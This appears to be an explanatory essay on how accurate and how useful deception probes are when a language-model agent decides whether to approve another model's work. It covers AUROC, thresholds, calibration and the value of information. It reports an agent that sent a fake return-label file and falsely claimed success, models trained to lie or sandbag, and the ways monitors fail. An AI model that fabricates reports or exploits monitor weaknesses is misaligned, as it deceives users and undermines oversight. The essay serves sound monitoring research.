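# Probe accuracy and probe usefulness when a language-model agent makes the decision

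## Probes, deciding agents and the two quantities being compared

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a language model's internal state whether some property holds, such as whether the model's latest statement is deceptive. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time. It is applied to a target model that has just finished a task for a user and written an account of what it did. A second language model, the deciding agent, has the task transcript and the probe's score, and must approve the account or hold it for a person to check. The 90% measures only the probe's accuracy. The probe's usefulness is how much its score improves the agent's decisions over those the agent would make from the transcript alone, which can be large, zero or negative for the same probe.

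In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the e-mail with the return label to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original filename, e-mailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. A deciding agent that reads the second transcript closely can find the substitution without a probe. If it sees only the final report, the probe's score may be the only sign that something is wrong.

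### How a probe works, and what other tools return

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. These numbers are the model's activations. To train a probe, developers collect texts with known labels, run them through the model and keep the activations from one layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this with prompts that do or do not ask for help with a cyberattack, and used a layer from the middle of the model. In its plainest form their probe computes

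score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The user then picks a threshold, and a score above it counts as an alarm. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny: Kramár and colleagues put it at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. Their findings fed into the probes that Google now runs in Gemini to catch misuse.

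Probes differ in their details, some of which affect what a correct answer means. For their deception probes, Zhang and colleagues ran finished transcripts from other models through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the activations come from a model reading the transcript rather than the one that wrote it. They used the highest token score instead of the average, so one suspicious phrase can flag a whole transcript. A language-model judge labelled the transcripts, so a probe counts as correct when it agrees with the judge.

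Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. They found that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. They did not use the results to make decisions about particular outputs.

An interpretability tool is any method that reads a model's internals and reports something about them, and a probe is the simplest kind. Most experiments with deciding agents have used more elaborate tools. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active "features". Researchers work out what each feature stands for from the texts in which it is most active. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to list the words the model would predict if computation stopped there (Barez, Wu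 and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Other tools return prose. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. The user inserts the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and adds a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations without being given a question. One model writes a description of an activation, another reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and the two are trained so that the reconstruction closely matches the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that the descriptions usually get the theme of the text right but can contain plainly false details about it.

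Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by how much the model's output would change if that part changed slightly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used it on models that make yes-or-no decisions about records with ten fields, getting one score per field.

These differences in form limit how far a result for one tool applies to another. A list of features or a written description can suggest a hypothesis the agent had not considered, and the agent may miss it. This failure hardly arises with a probe, because a probe's score measures one thing that its developer chose beforehand. The agent must still decide how much weight to give the score relative to everything else it has read, and results for other tools are more likely to apply to that decision.

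### Intrinsic accuracy, deployed utility and uplift

Intrinsic accuracy is how well a tool's output matches the true labels when someone scores it alone, with no agent involved. Deployed utility is how much better the deciding agent's decisions turn out with the tool than without it, counted in the costs of its errors. Write y for the truth about a case, a₀ for the action that the agent takes without the tool's output, a₁ for the action that it takes with it, and C(a, y) for the cost of taking action a when the truth is y. Then

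deployed utility = E[C(a₀, y)] − E[C(a₁, y)]

where E stands for the average over the cases that the agent will meet. The probe enters this formula only through a₁. However good its scores are, they count for nothing until they alter what the agent does.

Experiments usually measure uplift, a simpler quantity equal to the agent's success rate with the tool minus its success rate without it on the same cases. Barez and colleagues define a quantity of this form for human users and call it "explanation utility". Zhong and colleagues apply the idea to a language-model agent, which sees ten of a model's decisions and must predict further ones, either from those ten alone or with the output of a single tool added. If all mistakes are equally harmful, uplift and deployed utility rank tools identically. If some mistakes are more harmful than others, the two can rank tools differently and even have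 opposite signs. For example, a probe that prevents ten needless holds but lets one deceptive account through raises the agent's success rate, but it leaves the user worse off if that account does more damage than the ten delays.

Developers have decent reasons for mostly reporting intrinsic accuracy. They can compute it from a fixed set of labelled outputs, which makes it a static evaluation, and repeat it after every design change. It also does not depend on which agent will read the output, what else that agent will know or what consequences its errors will have, which the developer often cannot know. Agent experiments also require a lot of computation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an investigator agent 16 times on each of 56 target models, or 896 investigations per tool, and each investigation lasted until the agent had written 25,000 tokens. They considered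 it impractical to do this for every design decision, so they refined their tools against proxies that needed little computation and tested whether a tool's output was informative about the behaviour in question.

A user, by contrast, has a particular agent, stream of evidence and set of costs. Some developers partly account for these circumstances. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using an error rate that gives the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. They also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and passes the prompts in between to a language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. This is evidence that a probe is useful in a cascade, but the language model there classifies prompts without access to the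 probe's score, so the result does not show how well a model would weigh that score against other evidence.

### Planted behaviours and auditing games

To measure uplift, experimenters need cases in which they know the right answer, and they don't know the hidden faults of a real model. They therefore usually train a behaviour into a target model on purpose, called a planted behaviour, and then run an auditing game in which an investigator has to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game with human investigators. Researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, have 52 fictional biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal why. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and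 the fourth was the only one without access to the training data.

The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and it succeeded by searching through the features of a sparse autoencoder. It may not have needed the autoencoder, because when the researchers ran an ordinary semantic search over the training data with the same prompt, they found the revealing documents just as effectively. In a different test, which started from one of the model's odd recipes, the autoencoder led to the biases, while the semantic search found only more recipes. Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

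A person can play such a game only once, because they then know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language-model agent as the investigator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the same in the reward-model case, where agents with natural-language autoencoders beat the baselines. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), this use of agents has become a prominent way to test interpretability tools, but uplift on planted behaviours may not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

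### Where value can be lost

In the return-label example, the probe's score improves the decision only if four conditions hold. First, the score must be accurate on transcripts of this sort. Accuracy on other kinds doesn't guarantee this, as Kramár and colleagues found when probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Second, the score must add something to the deciding agent's other evidence. If the transcript shows an agent writing a fake label, even a perfect probe adds no new information. Third, the deciding agent must read the score and give it the proper weight, neither ignoring it nor taking it as proof. Sheshadri and colleagues place the "tool-to-agent gap" at this step: tools that surface good evidence in isolation fail to improve the agent's results. Fourth, the score must change an action that matters. If the deciding agent would have held the account anyway, becoming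 more confident leaves the decision and its consequences unchanged.

If any one of these steps fails completely, the deployed utility is zero, whatever happens at the others. Bad weighting can make it negative, because an agent that relies on a mistaken score may abandon a correct judgement.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in language processing drew much the same distinction decades ago. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, set out a general framework for evaluation, which they developed into a book in 1996. The book, as quoted in the summary of Spärck Jones's talk *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, ties intrinsic criteria to a system's own objective and extrinsic criteria to its function in a wider setting. For a translation program, translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors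 can correct the translation is an extrinsic one. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, explain that an extrinsic test of a component evaluates the whole system with and without it, which is the same comparison as uplift.

Even so, Belz (2009) complained in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* that almost all evaluation had become intrinsic, usually on grounds of cost, and collected cases in which intrinsic scores were misleading. In a comparison by Law and colleagues (2005), doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, yet made better diagnoses from the descriptions. Belz and Gatt tested 15 text-generation systems and found that eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another, but their correlations with three measures of task performance were either not significant or negative. A system can also score poorly on intrinsic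 measures and still work well for its task. Resnik and Lin give the example of search across languages, where crude word-for-word translation supports retrieval about as good as in a single language, because queries and documents contain enough repetition to make up for the errors.

Extrinsic tests are more practical when the user is a language model. They used to be slow largely because they needed people, and a doctor who has seen the graph can't then judge the same case as if they hadn't. An experimenter can run the same agent on the same case with and without the probe's score, and the agent remembers nothing from one run to the next. Belz had already noted that extrinsic tests can be automated when the user is a program, such as a search tool that contains a parser. But such a program handles its parser's output in a fixed way, whereas a language-model agent interprets what it receives,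 much as a person does, and can disregard it, rely on it too heavily or look for other evidence. Agents are also replaced more often than people. Any measured uplift therefore applies to one pairing of probe and agent, and may change with the next model release even though the probe's intrinsic accuracy stays the same.

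## What a probe's accuracy score measures and leaves out

Developers usually summarise a probe's intrinsic accuracy in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case, such as a deceptive transcript, above a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

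where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank cases the wrong way round. Only the order of the scores matters. If a developer squared every score between 0 and 1, the AUROC would stay the same.

An agent that approves or holds cases one at a time needs a threshold for the probe's score. Each threshold has a detection rate, the share of positive cases that score above it, and a false-alarm rate, the share of negative cases that score above it. The threshold and its two rates make up an operating point. AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, including many that no user would accept.

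Two probes with the same AUROC can catch different shares of deceptive transcripts at the same false-alarm rate. For example, two probes might rank 100 honest transcripts and 10 deceptive ones. Probe A ranks every deceptive transcript above 95 of the honest ones. Probe B ranks five deceptive transcripts above all the honest ones and the other five above only 90. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the user can tolerate no false alarms, A catches none of the deceptive transcripts and B catches half. If the user can tolerate false alarms on 5% of honest transcripts, A catches all the deceptive ones and B still catches half.

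Gao saw the two measures move in opposite directions in a real monitor, which predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. When Gao retrained the monitor to optimize only its performance at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already inspected the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% setting failed. Still, choosing the monitor with the higher AUROC would clearly have meant choosing the one that performed worse at the 10% setting.

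### False alarms per turn and detections per run

A probe's detection rate can depend heavily on its threshold, as results from the AgentDecept benchmark, the source of the return-label example, show. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts, on 332 runs by Gemini models. The judge had found falsification in 37 of them. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms it detected only 7 of the 37 runs, or 18.9%. At 2% it detected 21, or 56.8%, and at 5% it detected all 37. These percentages are rough because there were so few positive runs, but allowing one more percentage point of false alarms tripled the detection rate. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 36% of deceptive runs at 2% false alarms.

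The two rates have different units. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. An honest run therefore gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If a run has n turns, each with false-alarm rate p, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates that a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate per turn has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a ten-turn run. At 2% per turn, the chance over 16 turns is 28%. Both figures assume that false alarms are independent across turns. If they cluster in the same few runs, the 28% can be as low as 2%, and if no run has more than one, it rises to 32%.

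The AUROC itself narrows this range, assuming that Zhang and colleagues computed it over whole runs. At any threshold, every honest run above it outranks every deceptive run below it. Such wrongly ordered pairs cannot make up more than 1 − AUROC of all pairs, so

f × (1 − d) ≤ 1 − AUROC

where f is the false-alarm rate per run and d the detection rate per run. With d = 0.568 and an AUROC of 0.979, f is at most about 5%. The false alarms on these runs must therefore cluster, and the per-run rate is much better than independence would suggest. It may still be more than twice the 2% in the published figure.

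Gao measured both rates over the same larger unit and got a much worse result. The test used AgentDojo, in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to take over an agent. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at its 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Ten attempts is a demanding unit, and a system that tries each task once would need its own test. Users have to decide what counts as a case before these rates can describe the alarms they will actually get.

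### Base rates and precision

Even with both rates in the right unit, a deciding agent that receives an alarm needs another quantity, the chance that the alarm is true. This is the precision, and it depends on how common the behaviour is. If π is the share of cases that are positive,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an agent reviews 10,000 runs, 1% of them deceptive, and the probe detects 57% of deceptive runs and raises false alarms on 2% of honest ones. The probe flags 57 of the 100 deceptive runs and 198 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about 22% of its 255 alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

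A stricter threshold can lower precision. If it cut detection to 19% and false alarms to 1%, the probe would flag 19 deceptive runs and 99 honest ones, and precision would fall to 16%. False alarms would halve, but detections would drop by two thirds. For a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate (d/f), which here drops from 28.5 to 19.

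The prevalence of deception also varies between target models. Under the pressures built into AgentDecept, the judge found deception in 1.7% of the GPT-6 Astra runs and 24.8% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs that it could decide. If the probe still flagged 57% of deceptive runs and 2% of honest ones for both models, about a third of its alarms would be true for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 5, which the judge never found deceptive, every alarm would be false. Ordinary tasks put less pressure on agents, so prevalence outside the benchmark is probably lower.

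An alarm with 22% precision is still very informative, because it raises the probability of deception from 1% to 22%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.4%. Whether 22% justifies holding a run depends on how harmful it is to hold an honest run compared with letting a deceptive one continue, which none of these measures includes.

### Thresholds on new data

To set a threshold for 5% false alarms, a developer scores negative cases and finds the level that 5% of them exceed. Doing this with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance that m independent negative cases all fall below it is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops under 5% at m = 59. With fewer cases, even the highest observed score is not a safe threshold at that confidence level. For a 1% limit, the same calculation gives 299. Gao's monitor for a web-browsing agent had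 an AUROC of 0.874, but with only 23 independent cases, Gao could not set a threshold for either 5% or 10%.

The cases must also resemble those the probe will be used on. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set a linear probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold gave roughly 12% to 26% false alarms, depending on the target model and the source of the prompts. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20%.

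A probe can still rank cases well on new data when its threshold no longer works. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a test of a linear compliance detector across 20 subject domains, with the threshold fitted in one domain and applied in another. AUROC was nearly as high across domains as within them. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave a tolerable median of 7% in other domains, but in the worst twentieth of cases the rate was at least 26% to 31%. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have seen almost no problem. This failure is relatively easy to repair by resetting the threshold with negative cases from the new domain.

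### What the 2025 deception probes had learned

A new threshold does not help when the ranking fails. Deception probes have shown both kinds of failure. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers called probes promising but judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

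Part of the detection result came from the choice of threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile over individual tokens, although the probe's verdict used an average over the whole response. Setting the threshold per response reduced detection on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. This correction does not change the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

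Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender, and deny it when asked. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They trained a fresh probe for each model with the 2025 method. Median AUROC was 0.91 for models prompted to lie and 0.75 for models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases cleared, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes still had some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but their decisions at the fixed threshold were little better than chance.

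Lie detectors can also score much higher on lies a model was instructed to tell than on spontaneous ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the range fell to 0.53 to 0.72 for deception without instruction. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, so a detector's published score may mainly measure its performance on the kind of lie its users care about least.

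One explanation is that these probes partly detect things that merely accompany lying in the training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected false answers from models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even if the character believes the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

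But each false answer followed a character prompt and each true answer an ordinary one, so a probe could score well just by telling the prompts apart. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, the score of one of the 2025 probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes then ranked the answers in the wrong order more often than the right one. Two other probes' scores hardly changed, so the problem comes from particular training sets and not from linear probes in general.

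In another test, the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, most of them below 0.2, because they rated the wrong answer, which followed the instruction, as more truthful. The exception had ranked the original role-play answers backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that following instructions no longer correlated with truth. On Llama, this probe scored at least 0.976 on both role-play tests. They expect other confounding factors to remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confounders but still scored 0.171 on answers given under a shared character prompt.

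Carelessly splitting the data into training and test sets can hide such shortcuts. Suppose a developer writes 50 scenarios in which agents could collude, each with some prompts that instruct an agent to collude and some that instruct it to be honest. A random split puts prompts from the same scenario into both sets. The probe can then learn what the colluding instruction looks like in each scenario, such as the name of the option the agent should push for, and recognise it in the test. Testing the probe only on scenarios left out of training removes this advantage. The labels would still record only what the developer told the agent to do, not whether it went on to collude.

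Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate the result. In a published data set on refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Removing them from the test set raised the monitor's AUROC slightly, from 0.935 to 0.943. A developer can only find out whether overlap inflated a result by running the test without the overlapping requests.

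A probe's accuracy score also depends on the negative cases in the test set. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes that separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set. On 70 harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones, the same probes at the same thresholds wrongly flagged between 48 and 69. Easy negatives raise the AUROC, but an agent making a decision is most likely to want a probe's help with the hard ones, where the transcript alone leaves it unsure.

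Broader training data can recover much of the lost performance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Some of these probes are small neural networks that read many layers and tokens, which makes them more powerful than linear probes. On two tests in which agents pursue a hidden side task during ordinary work, the best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980. They also tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five, just above 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on the last, which may not have believed it had the goal.

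These results are good evidence that the earlier failures did not come from a fixed limit on what activations reveal. They are weaker evidence about how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. Hollinsworth and colleagues report detection rates at 1% false alarms on the side-task tests, but they set the threshold using the test data itself, which a user cannot do in advance. They warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

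### Calibration

A deciding agent can combine the probe's score with the transcript instead of treating the probe as an alarm, but the score then has to be reliable as a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups cases by score and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency across the groups.

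Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A forecaster who gives every case the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart. A probe that gives every positive case 0.3 and every negative case 0.2 ranks the cases perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured both for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They asked four oracles to name the secret word kept by each target model, one of 20 possible words. Depending on the oracle and the method, the oracles answered correctly on 17% to 65% of samples, so an agent that reads their answers needs to know which to believe. The table gives the range over the four oracles for five ways of obtaining a confidence. AUROC is the chance that a correct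 answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five fixed labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
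| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

An oracle's written confidence score is unreliable. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 22% of samples, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Scoring the candidate words works best. It also raises the oracle's accuracy, in one case from 22% to 59%, because it excludes generic replies such as "secret" that the oracle would otherwise give instead of the right word. However, this method requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown behaviour does not have. For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among samples, using five labelled words to tune the randomness of the sampling.

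A probe's score is calculated rather than written by the model, but a score between 0 and 1 can still be mistaken for a probability. Developers can correct the scores by fitting a rescaling to labelled cases. Torrielli and colleagues found that this gave nearly every method a low calibration error, but it could not improve the ranking of the answers, and therefore could not improve the AUROC.

Such a correction is reliable only to the extent that the new cases resemble the labelled ones. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the rescaled detector had a calibration error of 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains. A change in prevalence alone can make a score misleading. If a probe is calibrated on data in which half the cases are deceptive, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a case is deceptive. Where only 1% of cases are deceptive, the odds shrink by a factor of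 99, and the same score means a probability of about 8%. An agent that reads "0.9" beside an honest-looking transcript should treat these two situations very differently, but it can't tell from the score which one it is in, even if it generally copes well with unreliable sources.

### What a high score does establish

A high AUROC on well-separated test data shows that a simple calculation can extract information about the label from the target model's activations. That is enough for some research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), for example, uses AUROC to measure how separable different kinds of lies are inside a model, and leaves the trade-off with false alarms to future work. Gao treats a high AUROC as the first of three levels of evidence. The second requires the probe to improve on a good monitor that sees only the visible record, and the third requires a tested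 threshold with acceptable error rates.

A high AUROC also limits the false-alarm rate needed to reach a given detection rate. By the inequality above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 can detect half of the positive cases with a false-alarm rate of at most 4.2%. To guarantee the same detection rate at 1% false alarms, the AUROC must be at least 0.995, and at 0.1% it must be at least 0.9995. Differences in the third or fourth decimal place can therefore matter a great deal to a user who needs very few false alarms. The guarantee covers only cases like those in the test, and the user still has to find the threshold that achieves it.

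## What a reading is worth to an ideal decision-maker

Given the loss from each kind of mistake, we can calculate what a probe is worth to an ideal decision-maker, a hypothetical user who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Real agents fall short of this standard, and none can do better on average with the same evidence, so the calculation helps show whether a disappointing result is due to the probe or the agent.

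### The value of a signal

Without any signal, the ideal decision-maker has to treat all cases alike and picks the single action with the lowest average cost. With a signal S, such as a probe's score, it can choose a different action for each value of S. The value of the signal is the resulting fall in expected cost:

V(S) = minₐ E[C(a, y)] − E[ minₐ E[C(a, y) | S] ]

Here C(a, y) is again the cost of action a when the truth is y. The inner expectation on the right is the expected cost of an action given one particular value of S, and the outer one averages over the values that S can take. Ronald Howard developed this way of pricing information in the 1960s. If the user already has other evidence T, such as a transcript, both terms take it into account:

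V(S | T) = E[ minₐ E[C(a, y) | T] ] − E[ minₐ E[C(a, y) | S, T] ]

Neither quantity can be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore the signal. Either can be zero even when the signal is accurate, if the same action is best for every value of the signal.

### The approve-or-hold example

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad. Approving a bad output incurs a loss of 10, holding a good one incurs a loss of 1, and correct decisions incur no loss. If p is the probability that an output is bad, the expected loss is 10p for approving it and 1 − p for holding it, so holding is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. With no evidence, p is 10% for every output, so the ideal decision-maker holds them all. The average loss is then 0.90 per output, compared with 1.00 for approving them all.

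If the decision-maker adds a probe that flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, an alarm raises p to 50% and no alarm lowers it to 1.2%. The best rule is then to hold after an alarm and approve otherwise. Missed bad outputs add 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.10 to the expected loss, and needless holds add 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The total is 0.19, compared with 0.90 without the probe, so the probe is worth 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71.

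A deciding agent can also read the transcript. Suppose its own reading detects 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. With this reading alone, the agent's expected loss is 0.245, with 0.20 from missed bad outputs and 0.045 from needless holds. To work out what the probe adds, assume that the agent and the probe err independently given whether the output is bad, so the probe is as likely to catch a bad output the agent missed as one it noticed. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs.

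| Agent's reading | Probe | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Probability of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Alarm | 720 | 45 | 94% |
| Clears | Alarm | 180 | 855 | 17% |
| Flags | No alarm | 80 | 405 | 16% |
| Clears | No alarm | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% |

Only the last row is below 9.1%, so the best rule is to hold an output when either the agent or the probe flags it. Releasing 20 bad outputs adds a loss of 200, and holding 1,305 good ones adds 1,305, or 0.1505 per output in total. The probe is thus worth 0.245 − 0.1505 = 0.0945 to this agent, less than a seventh of its value to a user with no other evidence.

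All of the gain comes from outputs that the agent cleared on its own reading. Among these, the probe catches 180 of the 200 bad ones, which reduces the total loss by 1,800, and holds 855 good ones, which adds 855. When the agent flags an output, the best action is to hold it whether or not the probe flags it too. The exact gain depends on the probe and the agent making errors independently. If they tend to miss the same outputs, the gain shrinks, but it can't fall below 0.055 per output, because the agent could always follow the probe alone, for a loss of 0.19.

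The probe's value to the agent depends just as much on the losses from wrong decisions, even when its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. If the loss from approving a bad output is 3 instead of 10, the threshold for holding rises to 25%. The best rule is then to hold only when both flag, and the probe is worth 0.0165. If the loss is 43, the probe is worth about 0.68. Above about 385, it is worth nothing, because even an output that both have cleared is too risky to approve.

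Evidence that is usually right can still be worthless to a decision-maker. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an older experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected 7 of the 45 invalid plans and one of the 55 valid ones, so seven of its eight rejections were correct. They note that checking is worthwhile only if avoiding seven invalid plans outweighs running 100 checks and losing one valid plan. This compares checking with executing every plan, but a user could also reject every plan. If executing an invalid plan does ten times as much harm as losing a valid one, rejecting all 100 does as much harm as losing 55 valid plans, while following GPT-4 does as much as losing 381. The check has value only if executing an invalid plan does between about 0.14 and 1.4 times as much harm as losing a valid one.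 Outside that range, the user should make the same decision whatever GPT-4's verdict.

### When one signal is better for every decision

A developer often doesn't know the user's losses and wants a probe that is better whatever they are. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when this is possible, using a definition he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One signal is more informative than another if a user of the first can achieve any result that a user of the second can, whatever the available actions and their losses.

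This holds when the second signal is a noisy version of the first. Suppose adding random noise to probe A's score, without any other information, reproduces probe B's scores with the right frequencies for both good and bad outputs. A user of A could then imitate any strategy based on B, so B can never be worth more. Blackwell proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as whether an output is good or bad. If A is at least as good for every decision, then B is equivalent to a noisy version of A. Sherman and Stein extended the result to questions with more answers when the signals have finitely many values, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the restriction to finitely many values.

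For questions with two answers, probe A is at least as good as probe B for every user if A can match or exceed B's detection rate at every false-alarm rate. The user may randomise between thresholds to reach a given rate. When each probe only flags an output or doesn't, A meets this condition if it shifts the probability that the output is bad at least as far as B does in both cases, starting from even odds. A flag from A must raise the probability at least as much as a flag from B, and the absence of a flag must lower it at least as much.

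Neither the probe in the example nor the agent's own reading passes this test against the other. From even odds, an alarm from the probe raises the probability that the output is bad to 90%, and the absence of one lowers it to 10%. A flag from the agent raises it to 94%, but a clearance lowers it only to 17%. Which is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Following the probe is better only if approving a bad output does more than 4.5 times as much harm as holding a good one.

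Options that can't be ranked against each other are common even in simple problems. Blackwell considered a statistician who wants to know whether two characteristics are associated in a population and can sample from any of four groups, the people who have or lack each characteristic. Sampling from the rarest group is best for every decision that depends on the answer, and sampling from the most common is worst. The other two options can't be ranked except in special cases.

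AUROC ranks any two probes, so it must hide many of these cases. It can also rank them wrongly for an ideal user. A probe that scores every good output above every bad one has an AUROC of 0, yet it is worth as much as a perfect probe to someone who knows to reverse its scores. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent condition, that the better signal must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy, the basis of mutual information, is only one such measure, so higher mutual information doesn't guarantee a more valuable probe.

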